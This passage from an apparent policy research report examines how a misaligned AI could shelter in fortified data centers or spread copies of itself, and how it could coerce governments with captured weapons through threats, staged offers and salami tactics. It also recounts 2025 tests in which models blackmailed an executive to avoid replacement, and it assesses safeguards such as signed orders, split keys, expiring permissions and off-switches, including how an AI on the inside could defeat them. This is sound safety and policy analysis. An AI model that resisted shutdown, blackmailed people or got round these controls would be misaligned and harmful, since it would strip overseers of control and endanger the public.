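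The computers might last longer than the cooling. In 2024, Meta reported about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. At that rate, even if every fault were permanent, a site with no technicians would take about seven years to lose half its chips. But a broken pump or a leak could stop many chips at once.

An AI in a sealed bunker needs a link to whatever it commands. If people cut the cables and jammed or destroyed the antennas, the AI could keep running but could not give orders.

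### The threat to strike data centers

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states cannot reliably protect a large AI project from rivals determined to stop it. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Adding many more chips later would be extremely difficult. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, recruit people who work there, or threaten something else the owner values.

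The strategy treats missiles as close to a last resort. A state would start with spying, then move on to secret sabotage. If these failed, it might openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply, and only then consider bombing it. The strategy also recommends building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Dugway, in the Utah desert, fits this advice better than a base beside a large town.

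These difficulties are much greater for the world's largest supercomputer than for a small site. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that cooling the supercomputer underground is a far harder engineering problem. A state could probably bury 5,000 chips, and existing bunkers might have room for some of them. The argument therefore applies more strongly to an AI that needs to train better versions of itself than to one that only needs to keep running.

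Bombing a data center on a military base would be an attack on a state's armed forces. If that state had nuclear weapons, a rival might hesitate even when it was sure that the AI was dangerous. The rival might also have trouble convincing the state of the danger, since the AI would have a strong incentive to tell the state that the accusation was a pretext for war.

### Protection from the owner

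The defenses that protect a military site from a rival also protect it, to some extent, from the country that owns it. The rock above an underground site stops that country's bombs as well as the rival's. A base with its own reactor keeps running after the local utility cuts the power. Guards who keep out enemy saboteurs might also keep out officials sent to shut the AI down, if they believed the officials' orders were fake.

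The military that owns a protected site is better placed than a rival to shut down a rogue AI there, because its staff are already inside, have keys and know where the switches are. The owner may need only one willing technician, while a rival may have no good option short of a very large attack. To use the site as a shelter, an AI would have to deceive or replace the people there. That would be easier if the military had automated the doors, guard duties and reactor controls to save on staff.

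The owner could also install a hand-operated power switch that no computer can override. It would work against a misaligned AI, but a spy or disloyal employee could use it too. A military worried mainly about foreign sabotage might therefore leave it out, or put it deep inside the site, where only a few people could reach it.

Protecting AI services as a whole creates a similar conflict. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI systems more resilient so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops. Backup sites and spare power would help the country's AI survive an enemy attack, but if that AI turned out to be misaligned, they would also help it survive its owner's attempts to stop it.

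Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals formally agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also mention off-switches that several states would control jointly. Such agreements would make AIs easier to stop, but each state would have to accept that its rivals could disable its most valuable computers. The Pentagon, however, is planning self-sufficient bases for ordinary military reasons, and these would be harder to shut down from outside.

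### An AI that needs no bunker

An AI could also survive by copying itself to many servers. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers at once, as Vox points out. Suppose an AI has copies at 50 ordinary sites, and people have a 95 percent chance of finding and removing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

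A single bunker would have to be very secure to protect a rogue AI as well as hiding many copies would if the searches for them were independent. They probably would not be, because a method that found one copy might find them all. A surviving copy on a few chips would also be much weaker than an AI with a whole data center.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants dealt with a spreading AI of this kind and had no single building to bomb. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind a global cyberattack and that nobody knew the agents' motives.

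In a 2025 study, Vermeer examines what a government could do in such a case. He considers only methods that could work worldwide and that the United States might use quickly by itself. He leaves out cutting power to data centers and bombing them because he thinks either would be hard to do everywhere at once. The table summarizes his three options.

| Option | Intended effect | Cost to everyone else | Main weakness |
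|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage the AI's electronics | Wrecked power grids and possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings may shield the AI's computers |
| Internet shutdown | Copies of the AI can no longer spread or coordinate | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and essential services | It contains the AI but does not remove it |
| Specialized AI tools | Other programs use up the AI's computing power or delete it | People might lose control of the tools too | Nobody has built tools known to work |

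Vermeer estimates that the electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 weapons. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. A hardened base with its own reactor would also withstand the pulse much better than a hospital or a water company, so using a pulse against an AI sheltered there could hurt people more than it hurt the AI.

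Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has so many alternative routes. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 places, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. People would then have to hunt for the AI without the internet.

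Vermeer thinks the specialized tools look more promising than the other options, though they are highly speculative. One type would multiply and compete with the AI for computing power. The other would hunt for copies of the AI and delete them, and it could use whole data centers while the AI had only stolen machines. But a tool independent enough to beat the AI might itself be hard to control. Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan with other countries before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one.

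If authorities know where an AI is running, they have simpler options, such as cutting the power to a data center or a region. An AI in a known bunker might therefore be easier to deal with than one that has spread, even if the bunker is very strong.

An AI might not need to hide or spread if people did not want to switch it off, as in the scenario Shulman described to Patel in which the AI waits. A military at war might keep a suspect AI running because it needed the AI to find targets and move supplies. According to 李, the Army's long-term plan is for campuses with their own power plants that combine commercial computing with sensitive military work. This could add to the reluctance, since shutting down a campus could cut off both soldiers and civilian customers.

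## Whether an AI could coerce by holding weapons hostage

People might also leave a dangerous AI running because they feared what it would do if they tried to stop it. An AI that controlled weapons could use that fear to protect itself or to demand things it could not simply take, such as a factory with its workers still inside, and it might succeed without firing a weapon.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how such threats work in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, which means taking something directly, from coercion, which means making the victim hand it over. Unlike brute force, which works only when used, the power to hurt is most effective when held in reserve. Coercion can also secure people's cooperation, which force alone cannot. An AI unable to do physical work could use weapons to destroy a power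 plant, but it would need willing or frightened people to run one.

The second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes deterrence, which uses a threat to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which uses a threat to make someone act. An AI would be deterring people if it threatened to attack anyone who cut its power, and compelling a government if it threatened to attack unless the government built it a data center. Compellence is usually harder because the AI would have to set a deadline, say how much would satisfy it and often start hurting people before they gave in, whereas it could deter them by making the threat and waiting.

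But the AI could not wait forever with captured weapons. If 2 percent of an idle drone force became unusable each day, as in the earlier example, half the force would be unusable after about five weeks.

### When giving in makes sense

A threat works only if the target believes the AI will attack after a refusal and hold back after compliance. A target that expects to be attacked either way has no reason to comply.

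A simple condition captures both beliefs. Let *D* be the damage the AI threatens, *c* the cost of conceding, *q* the chance of an attack after a refusal and *r* the chance of an attack despite compliance. Refusing costs the target *qD* on average, while conceding costs *c* + *rD*. The target should therefore concede only if

*qD* > *c* + *rD*.

The table applies this to a few invented cases. Damage and cost are in the same units, whatever those are.

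| Damage (*D*) | Cost of conceding (*c*) | Attack after refusal (*q*) | Attack despite compliance (*r*) | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from conceding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 30% | 15% | 300 | 350 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 200 | 30% | 5% | 300 | 250 | Concede |
| 2,000 | 200 | 30% | 15% | 600 | 500 | Concede |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 5% | 900 | 950 | Refuse |

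Conceding becomes the better choice if the chance of an attack despite compliance falls from 15 to 5 percent. An AI that nobody trusts to keep its word would therefore struggle to coerce people. In this example, doubling the damage also makes conceding the better choice, so a large enough threat can make up for some distrust. But if people think an attack is equally likely whether or not they comply, no threat is large enough.

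The last row describes a demand that would harm people almost as much as the attack, such as giving the AI permanent control of the country. Accepting it would not be worthwhile even if refusing carried a 90 percent chance of attack. Agreeing to leave the AI alone would do much less harm at first, so an AI would probably have more success deterring a shutdown than forcing a surrender.

### What could make an AI's promises credible

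Schelling points out that a deterrent promise becomes more credible over time, because each day without an attack is evidence that the side that made it will hold back. Someone demanding a concession has a much harder time proving in advance that they won't come back for another, unless they have a long record of keeping their word. A misaligned AI would have the opposite record if people had just learned that it had been deceiving them for years.

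The AI could try to build trust by trading in small steps, such as giving back one captured base for each shipment of chips, so that either side could stop if the other cheated. Giving back all its weapons would be more convincing but would leave it with nothing to threaten people with. It could also let people inspect its code. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a proposal for AIs to prove their intentions to each other by showing their code, but warn that an AI could fake it. People would have even more trouble verifying the code, because they cannot check a large model line by line.

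The best reason to believe an AI's promises may be that it needs human workers until robots can replace them. If the AI demanded robots, it would be asking people to remove that reason.

Needing people also makes the AI's threat less believable. Schelling describes a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is hidden. The captive stays silent because both of them know that a dead man can't reveal anything. An AI that threatened to destroy the city whose engineers kept it running would have much the same problem.

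An AI might be unable to keep even a sincere promise. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that a bug might halt an AI while it was improving itself, and that weapons it no longer controlled might keep attacking. People would have to include that danger in *r*.

### Threats between states

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change and threatened force. States sometimes made threats jointly, so these cases contain 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of the pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

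Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16 percent of the time. After allowing for other factors, such as the balance of conventional forces, there was no statistically reliable difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. American threats failed to free the crew of the USS *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 or the hostages in Tehran in 1979, though releasing them would have been a small concession for either government.

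*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), an earlier article by the same researchers, offers an explanation. Threats work better when the state making them could seize what it wants anyway and would lose little by carrying them out. Nuclear weapons usually meet neither condition, since they destroy territory rather than capture it and using them would turn much of the world against the attacker. Captured drones or missiles with ordinary warheads might be more useful for coercion, because an AI could carry out a small part of its threat and then stop. They would also be easier to obtain than nuclear weapons.

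The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which examined 52 pairs of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimated that that side was more than ten times as likely as its opponent to achieve its basic goals.

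Each side in this dispute rejects the other's data. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. Studies based on it can also count a military victory as successful coercion, as with the 1991 Gulf War, which took place because the threat had failed. Kroenig (2013) replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that his rivals' results were bizarre, because some implied that military weakness helps a state make successful threats. A reader answered that the result for conventional strength was statistically significant in only 1 of 69 versions of the analysis.

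Success rates can also mislead because strong states may ask for more. A contributor to Duck of Minerva imagines a strong state that demands 90 percent of what is in dispute and a weak one that demands 30 percent. If each succeeds half the time, the strong state gains three times as much. An AI with a powerful arsenal could likewise fail often and still gain a great deal.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, think both sides have drawn conclusions from the wrong cases, because most threats by nuclear states don't involve nuclear weapons. They find only ten real nuclear threats of this kind since 1945, of which three succeeded at least in part. Their argument, published in a journal in 2026 as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, emphasizes surprise. In most crises, states that would give in to a nuclear threat back out before anyone makes one,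 so the states that remain are hard to frighten. A target that did not expect a nuclear threat has had no chance to back out beforehand and may suddenly find itself badly outmatched.

An AI that revealed its control of an arsenal would probably surprise everyone, which might make coercion more likely to succeed. The main example of a successful surprise is the American threat against Japan in 1945. But Japan surrendered only after atomic bombs had destroyed two of its cities, so the case is poor evidence that an AI could win by threats alone.

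Another finding suggests that people would resist an AI's largest demands. According to *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, states with far smaller arsenals usually give in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten their existence. In that case, they are willing to run very high risks, which can deter the stronger side.

This history is difficult to apply to an AI. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats lack credibility partly because the coercing state's survival is rarely at stake. An AI facing deletion would have much more at stake and might not care about its reputation, so people might take its threats more seriously. But they would have less reason to believe its promises than those of a government with borders, trade and a future to protect.

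### What ransomware victims do

Ransomware gangs are closer to an AI in that they are strangers whose promises nobody can enforce. A gang either encrypts a victim's files and sells the key, or steals them and demands payment not to publish them. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80 percent of the incidents it handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment.

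Ransomware victims who pay for a decryption key soon learn whether it works, but they can never be sure that a gang they paid to delete stolen files did so. Sophos' survey report *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48 percent of victims with encrypted data paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the rate at 15 percent among its clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted. Much of this gap may come from comparing different groups of victims. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports a smaller difference among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2025, when 23 percent of all victims paid, compared with 19 percent of those whose data was only stolen.

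Changes over time are better evidence that broken promises matter. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid in 2021, in the first big extortion campaign based only on stolen data. Payment rates have since declined, and victims have had reasons to become more suspicious. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In 2026, leaked chat logs from another gang exposed the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Better backups and clearer legal advice probably contributed to the decline too.

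Low payment rates have not ended ransomware. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. Threats take little effort to make, so a gang can profit even if most victims refuse to pay. An AI might also need only one government to give in. If it threatened ten, and each had an independent 15 percent chance of conceding, the chance of at least one conceding would be about 80 percent. But the governments would talk to each other, and ten threats might unite them against the AI.

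A company that refuses to pay for stolen data risks embarrassment and lawsuits, but not its survival. Governments might behave differently if lives were at stake. In Sophos' survey, 72 percent of state and local governments paid, the highest share of any sector.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would use blackmail to protect themselves. In the best-known test, a model managing email for an invented company learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Researchers gave versions of this test to 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair 96 percent of the time, and several other models did so about 80 percent of the time.

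The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Many models also suspected they were being tested, but this did not explain the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the cases where it said the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it said it was a test.

Later models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never resorted to blackmail in these tests. However, it often recognized that it was being tested, and it misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing the tests.

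These experiments show that some models of that time would make a threat without anyone telling them to. No real executive had to decide whether to give in, so the experiments do not show whether the threat would have worked. They also show little about threats made with weapons, because a model could carry out its threat with a single email, whereas an AI threatening a country would have to keep its weapons working and its computers safe while the country decided what to do.

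### Offers to governments and factions

Shulman thinks an AI would combine threats with offers. He told Patel that it might release a disease that kills slowly while holding the cure, so that everyone could see that people who surrendered survived. This would make both the threat and the offer credible, because the harm would already be under way and the survivors would be evidence that the AI kept its promises. An AI could use captured weapons in a similar but weaker way, by attacking only the countries that refused its demands.

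An AI could also threaten leaders personally. If it had broken into enough phones and security systems, it might know where a president was at any moment. Conceding might harm the country a great deal but the president very little, so a frightened president might give in to a threat that the government as a whole would resist. Other officials could then remove the president or ignore the orders.

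If an AI offered technology to countries behind in the AI race, Shulman expects it would ask for a server farm or workers to build robots in return. These countries could check some of the benefits right away, and each would worry that a rival might accept if it refused. Patel hoped no government would be foolish enough to accept such a bargain, though he added that the AI could pretend to be a criminal gang that needed computers. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, including that it had never agreed to obey the people who made it.

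An offer can make up for a lack of trust. If the AI gives the target a benefit worth *B*, the target should concede when *qD* > *c* − *B* + *rD*. In the table's first case, the target loses 300 by refusing and 350 by conceding, so any benefit worth more than 50 would make conceding the better choice. The AI would have to deliver the benefit before the target concedes, because a promised reward from an untrusted AI is worth little.

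People could also make threats, such as to destroy the AI's data centers, but Shulman fears that even mutual destruction might not deter an AI. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of a model, so it may favor goals that place little value on any one copy. An AI with such goals could accept a devastating war if a few copies survived in a "seed" facility of the kind described earlier, though it would have much more to lose before it had one.

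Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even a benevolent AI might threaten a global catastrophe to make everyone cooperate with its plans. An early AI that is short of time might choose this crude method over a more careful one. The danger grows if there are two such AIs, because each could build a weapon that automatically destroys the world unless its own demand is met, and no one can satisfy both demands if they conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw away their steering wheels.

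### Coercion with only partial control

An AI might be able to coerce a country without being able to aim any weapons. If it could shut down the country's air defense radars, it could threaten to leave the country open to attack by a rival. It could switch the radars back on as soon as the government complied, so the government could see at once whether the AI was keeping its word. This would pressure the country without directly killing anyone. Schelling observes that landlords rarely evict tenants by force, because turning off the water and electricity works more slowly but is less likely to provoke violence. But slow pressure would also give technicians time to repair the radars.

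An AI might also threaten one state to pressure another. Downes and Glaser classify Israel's nuclear signals in 1973 and Pakistan's in 1990 as threats aimed at their ally, the United States, rather than at their enemies. An AI that controlled a few of one country's missiles might threaten to fire them at a neighbor, hoping that the first country would make concessions to avoid a war. But the neighbor might attack the missiles first, particularly if it did not believe that an AI was responsible for the threat.

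The AI could also keep each demand too small to be worth fighting over. Schelling calls this "salami tactics" and compares it to a child who is told not to go in the water but dips its feet in, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. In the table's first case, the target should refuse a demand for 200 but accept one for less than 150, so an AI could ask for 100 twice. If it attacked nobody after the first concession, the target might trust it more and accept the second demand more easily.

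A government that saw the pattern could consider the likely later demands when deciding how to answer the first one, and refuse from the start. Schelling suggests that a reputation for sometimes reacting strongly to minor trespasses can discourage them. To earn that reputation with an AI, the government might have to risk an attack over something as minor as one shipment of chips.

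## Designing weapons that cannot be commandeered

A government would have less reason to give in to an AI's threats if its weapons could not obey the AI. The locks, codes and two-person rules on nuclear weapons serve a similar purpose, and engineers could adapt many of them to drones and missiles. Each protective measure prevents at least one of the four conditions an AI would need: that captured weapons obey it, stay out of their owners' control, keep working and reach targets that matter. Most of these measures make weapons slower or less reliable in a war, so commanders have reasons to leave them out.

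### Signed orders

A weapon can check an order the same way it checks a software update. An officer's device signs the order with a secret key, and the weapon ignores anything without a valid signature. Each order also needs a serial number and a time, so nobody can record a real order and send it again later. An AI that got into the radio network but did not have the key could not make the weapons obey.

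Signing takes a fraction of a second, but managing the keys is hard. If an enemy captures a signing device, the army has to cancel the device's key on every weapon that accepts it, including those out of contact. If the officer who holds the key dies, soldiers may be unable to use their weapons. Handing out more keys reduces this risk but increases the risk that one is stolen.

Signatures give much less protection against an AI inside the command system. If a server signs orders automatically, an AI running on it can sign its own. If an officer signs by clicking a button, the AI could display one order and submit another. Some banks guard against a similar threat from infected computers by giving customers a small separate device that shows the payment before they approve it. Such a device could show an officer the target and the number of weapons, but the officer would still have to judge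 whether the target was right.

### Authority split among several people

An army could require more than one signature. Suppose three officers hold keys, and an AI has a 5 percent chance of deceiving each of them, independently of the others. If an order needs any two keys, the chance that the AI can forge one is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If all three officers rely on the same AI-made picture of the battlefield, any falsehood in it that fools one will fool all three, and the chance of a forged order returns to 5 percent. Even if only one percentage point of each officer's 5 percent risk comes from a shared source, the chance of a forged order doubles to about 1.5 percent.

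Splitting authority can also make valid orders more likely to fail. If each of three officers is independently unreachable 10 percent of the time, an order that needs any two of their keys fails about 3 percent of the time, and one that needs all three fails about 27 percent.

| Keys needed, out of three | Forged order, officers deceived independently | Forged order, one shared picture | Valid order fails |
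|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 5% | 27% |

Requiring two of three officers to turn their keys is a good compromise if the officers have separate information. If they all rely on the same information, extra keys add delay but no security. An army would therefore gain more by having one officer check the original satellite images and another phone the unit that reported the target than by adding a fourth officer. These checks take minutes, so they suit a planned attack much better than defense against an incoming missile.

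The figures for valid orders also hold only if officers lose contact independently. If a single strike or jammer cuts off all three officers 10 percent of the time, an order fails 10 percent of the time no matter how many keys it needs.

### Permission that runs out

An army can make weapons that stop working unless someone renews their permission. The idea dates back at least to a 1907 Hague convention, which allowed floating contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Similarly, a drone could have a timer that disables it unless a signed message from headquarters resets the countdown.

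This makes it harder for an AI to keep captured weapons working. An AI that took over a drone network but could not renew permission would lose the drones when their clocks ran out. But so would an army that lost contact with its own drones. Suppose headquarters renews permission constantly while communications work, and breakdowns last six hours on average, with lengths that follow an exponential distribution. The chance that a breakdown lasts longer than a permission of *H* hours is then

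e^(−*H*/6).

If permission lasted one hour, 85 percent of breakdowns would disable the drones, compared with 2 percent if it lasted 24 hours. Most commanders would choose the longer period, but an AI might need only a day to seize a capital.

### Physical limits and separate ammunition

Limits on range or arming stop a weapon from reaching or damaging important targets. A small battery limits range reliably because no remote command can increase its capacity. Armies also control what weapons can reach by choosing where to store them, but short-range drones stored far from a capital cannot quickly help defend it.

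A boundary written in software is easier to remove. The Chinese drone maker DJI used to block its drones from flying near sensitive places such as airports. In January 2025, it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots could dismiss. DJI made the change openly, but an AI that controlled an update channel could make a similar one secretly.

Fuzes, the devices that set off warheads, already have physical safeguards. American safety standards require at least two independent safety features, and at least one must stay locked until the fuze senses that the weapon is being launched or has been launched. These features prevent accidents in storage, but they would not stop an AI that could launch the weapon. A pin that a soldier must pull by hand would give better protection.

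Storing ammunition apart from weapons also forces an AI to rely on people. If fitting a warhead to a drone takes five minutes, 100 soldiers could arm 1,000 drones in 50 minutes. The number of soldiers needed matters more than the delay, because any of them might ask what the attack was for.

Storing ammunition apart from weapons can slow an army's response to a surprise attack. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, much of the US Army's antiaircraft ammunition was in depots, and only 4 of its 31 antiaircraft batteries got into action. An army that fears a sudden drone attack might therefore prefer to keep its drones armed, which would remove this protection against an AI that commandeers them.

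### Jamming against recall

Designers also have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its owners, and no choice protects against both an enemy and a misaligned AI. If the drone lands or flies home, its owners can jam it to stop it after a misaligned AI takes control, but an enemy can stop it that way too. If it continues its mission alone, the enemy's jamming fails, but the owners cannot recall it.

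Drones that abort when they lose their link become very expensive under heavy jamming. If an enemy jams a share *j* of an army's drones, the army has to launch 1/(1 − *j*) times as many to get the same number through. That means twice as many if half are jammed, and ten times as many if 90 percent are. An army losing most of its drones to jamming therefore has a much stronger reason to prefer drones that need no link.

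Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes missions behind enemy lines in which jammed drones fly without input from a pilot. Nobody can verify what these drones saw or targeted, even after they strike. He is mainly concerned with who is legally responsible, and he points out that once an enemy jams a drone, only what people did before launch remains relevant.

Protection against a misaligned AI would have to come before launch too. A drone could require two fresh signatures to take off and then have built-in limits, such as a timer and a small battery. These limits would reduce the damage from a mistaken launch but could not undo it. If 1,000 drones took off on a forged order and officers noticed ten minutes later, the officers could recall the drones still in the air only if those drones were accepting commands.

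An army could reduce the conflict by using different settings in peace and war. Enemies don't normally jam its drones in peacetime, so making them land when they lose contact would rarely disrupt their missions. Soldiers could change the setting by hand when a war began. The protection would disappear just when a crisis gave an AI more opportunities for deception, but it would cover the long periods between wars.

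A setting that limits a weapon to semi-autonomous operation would have to be a physical switch to give much protection against a misaligned AI. According to Just Security, only doctrine and policy keep some weapons capable of full autonomy in a semi-autonomous role. Such rules bind soldiers, but they would not stop an AI that could change the weapon's mode.

### Who holds the off-switch

An emergency shutdown helps owners take back control of captured weapons, but an AI that controls the main network could block the shutdown message unless it travels by a separate route. Rockets on American test ranges have often carried their own radio receivers and explosive charges, so that a safety officer could destroy a rocket that went off course even if its guidance computer had failed. American nuclear missiles carry a destruct system on test flights but not when they are on alert. A common explanation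 is that an enemy who learned the destruct signal could use it to stop a real attack.

A universal shutdown code for drones would have the same weakness. An enemy who stole it could disarm the whole force on the first day of a war. A misaligned AI could use it to disable the forces that might attack its data center. In a coup, the AI could keep a few weapons running and shut down all the others.

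Suppose an army keeps the universal code at 20 bases so that any of them can act in an emergency, and there is a 2 percent chance of theft at each. The chance that someone steals the code is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If each base has a different code that stops only its own weapons, the expected loss is just 2 percent of the force. But to stop the whole force, all 20 bases would have to act. If each has a 90 percent chance of acting in time, the army would stop 90 percent of its weapons on average, though it would stop all of them only 12 percent of the time.

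Switches that work only by hand are much harder to steal, but they cannot stop drones that are already in the air.

In June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system, according to LexBlog's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026). This removes an off-switch at the supplier that an intruder could capture, but it leaves only the government able to stop a misaligned model. The government could still have its own switch, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists "steerable, controllable" systems among the memorandum's aims.

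### Several suppliers and several commanders

By the earlier calculation, an army that buys from several independent suppliers is less likely to lose half of its fleet to an AI, but more likely to lose a quarter. Most of the extra cost comes from duplicated work, since each supplier's weapons need their own tests, training and spare parts.

The Trump administration also wants several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) quotes NSPM-11's statement that earlier policies had created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Forethought recommends using several independent AI projects because a single project could put the same secret loyalty into every system. Buying from several companies would not remove that risk if they all relied on the same AI model.

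Forethought also proposes that no single person should be able to control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking officials, and judges might be able to veto orders. Forethought wrote this rule mainly to guard against human plotters. A misaligned AI could get around it by advising every official who had to approve the order.

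Forethought admits that such rules are hard to design. Overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would also make it easier for someone seeking power to get rid of them. It therefore wants governments to start work on the rules before AI is capable enough to help with a coup.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it two months before the memo that set its deadlines, Vincent reports. A single headquarters could improve security by setting one standard for keys and updates, but it would also give an AI one place from which to influence many weapons.

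A Senate committee has proposed a robotics command that would prepare forces and write doctrine but use its weapons through other combatant commands, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). This would spread control more widely by involving more commanders in each attack, as long as they did not all depend on the same AI for advice.

### When the AI is already inside

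Most of these measures were easier to design when the main threat was an outsider. An AI that has been given access may be able to request a signature, renew permission or write the report that persuades officers to use their keys. The measures that hold up best require a person to do something by hand. Even these can fail, because an AI that manages supplies could send warheads to a drone unit and describe the delivery as part of an exercise.

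| Measure | Condition it mainly denies | Where it stands | When the AI has installed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed orders | Obeying the AI | In use for nuclear orders and on some other military links | Fails if the AI can sign or control what officers see |
| Split authority | Obeying the AI | In use for nuclear weapons, proposed for military AI | Fails if the officers share the AI's picture |
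| Expiring permission | Continuing to work | In use on some mines, mostly an idea for drones | Fails if the AI can renew it |
| Physical range and arming limits | Reaching what matters | In use | Mostly holds |
| Ammunition stored apart | Continuing to work | Common in peacetime | Holds while people do the loading and ask questions |
| Separate shutdown | Staying out of the owners' control | In use on test ranges, uneven elsewhere | Holds if people realize they need it |
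| Several suppliers | Obeying the AI | Partly in use | Fails if the suppliers share a misaligned model |

Robots that load drones would weaken the measures that hold up best, because no soldier would be left to refuse to fit the warheads.

Forethought proposes two ways to check the AI itself. Developers could compute a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. A later change in the model's fingerprint would show that someone had altered the model. This would catch tampering but not misalignment that was already present when training ended. Outside auditors could look for that misalignment if they had access to the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that trained it. Forethought says that finding hidden loyalties needs more research, so a clean audit would be useful evidence but not proof.

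### What American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for more input. Operators must have clear procedures for turning the weapon's functions on and off. The directive's rules against tampering do not require signed orders, split keys or separate ammunition.

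The 2012 version set a limit on time but not on area. Scharre (2023) concludes from the new wording that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on both. These limits are useful against a misaligned AI if they are in hardware, because an AI that writes the mission file can set any limits the file contains.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms differ substantially from those in the approved version. A major software update would require a review, but a few lines of hidden code that nobody thought were important probably would not.

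The directive has large gaps for this purpose. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones or software that is not part of a weapon. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks do not need the senior review. Breaking Defense reported that the deputy defense secretary can also waive most of the review for urgent military needs, and that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to undergo it.

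NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. CSIS notes that this is the first time the directive has had a fixed schedule for revision. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with AI, but they also give each administration frequent chances to loosen the rules. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security.

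Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Hegseth in June how the Pentagon would preserve its safeguards on such a short timetable. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his concern that foreign adversaries could cause accidents by manipulating weapons the military fielded in a hurry.

Compliance with existing rules is also a problem. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog. Officials said the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its own guidelines.

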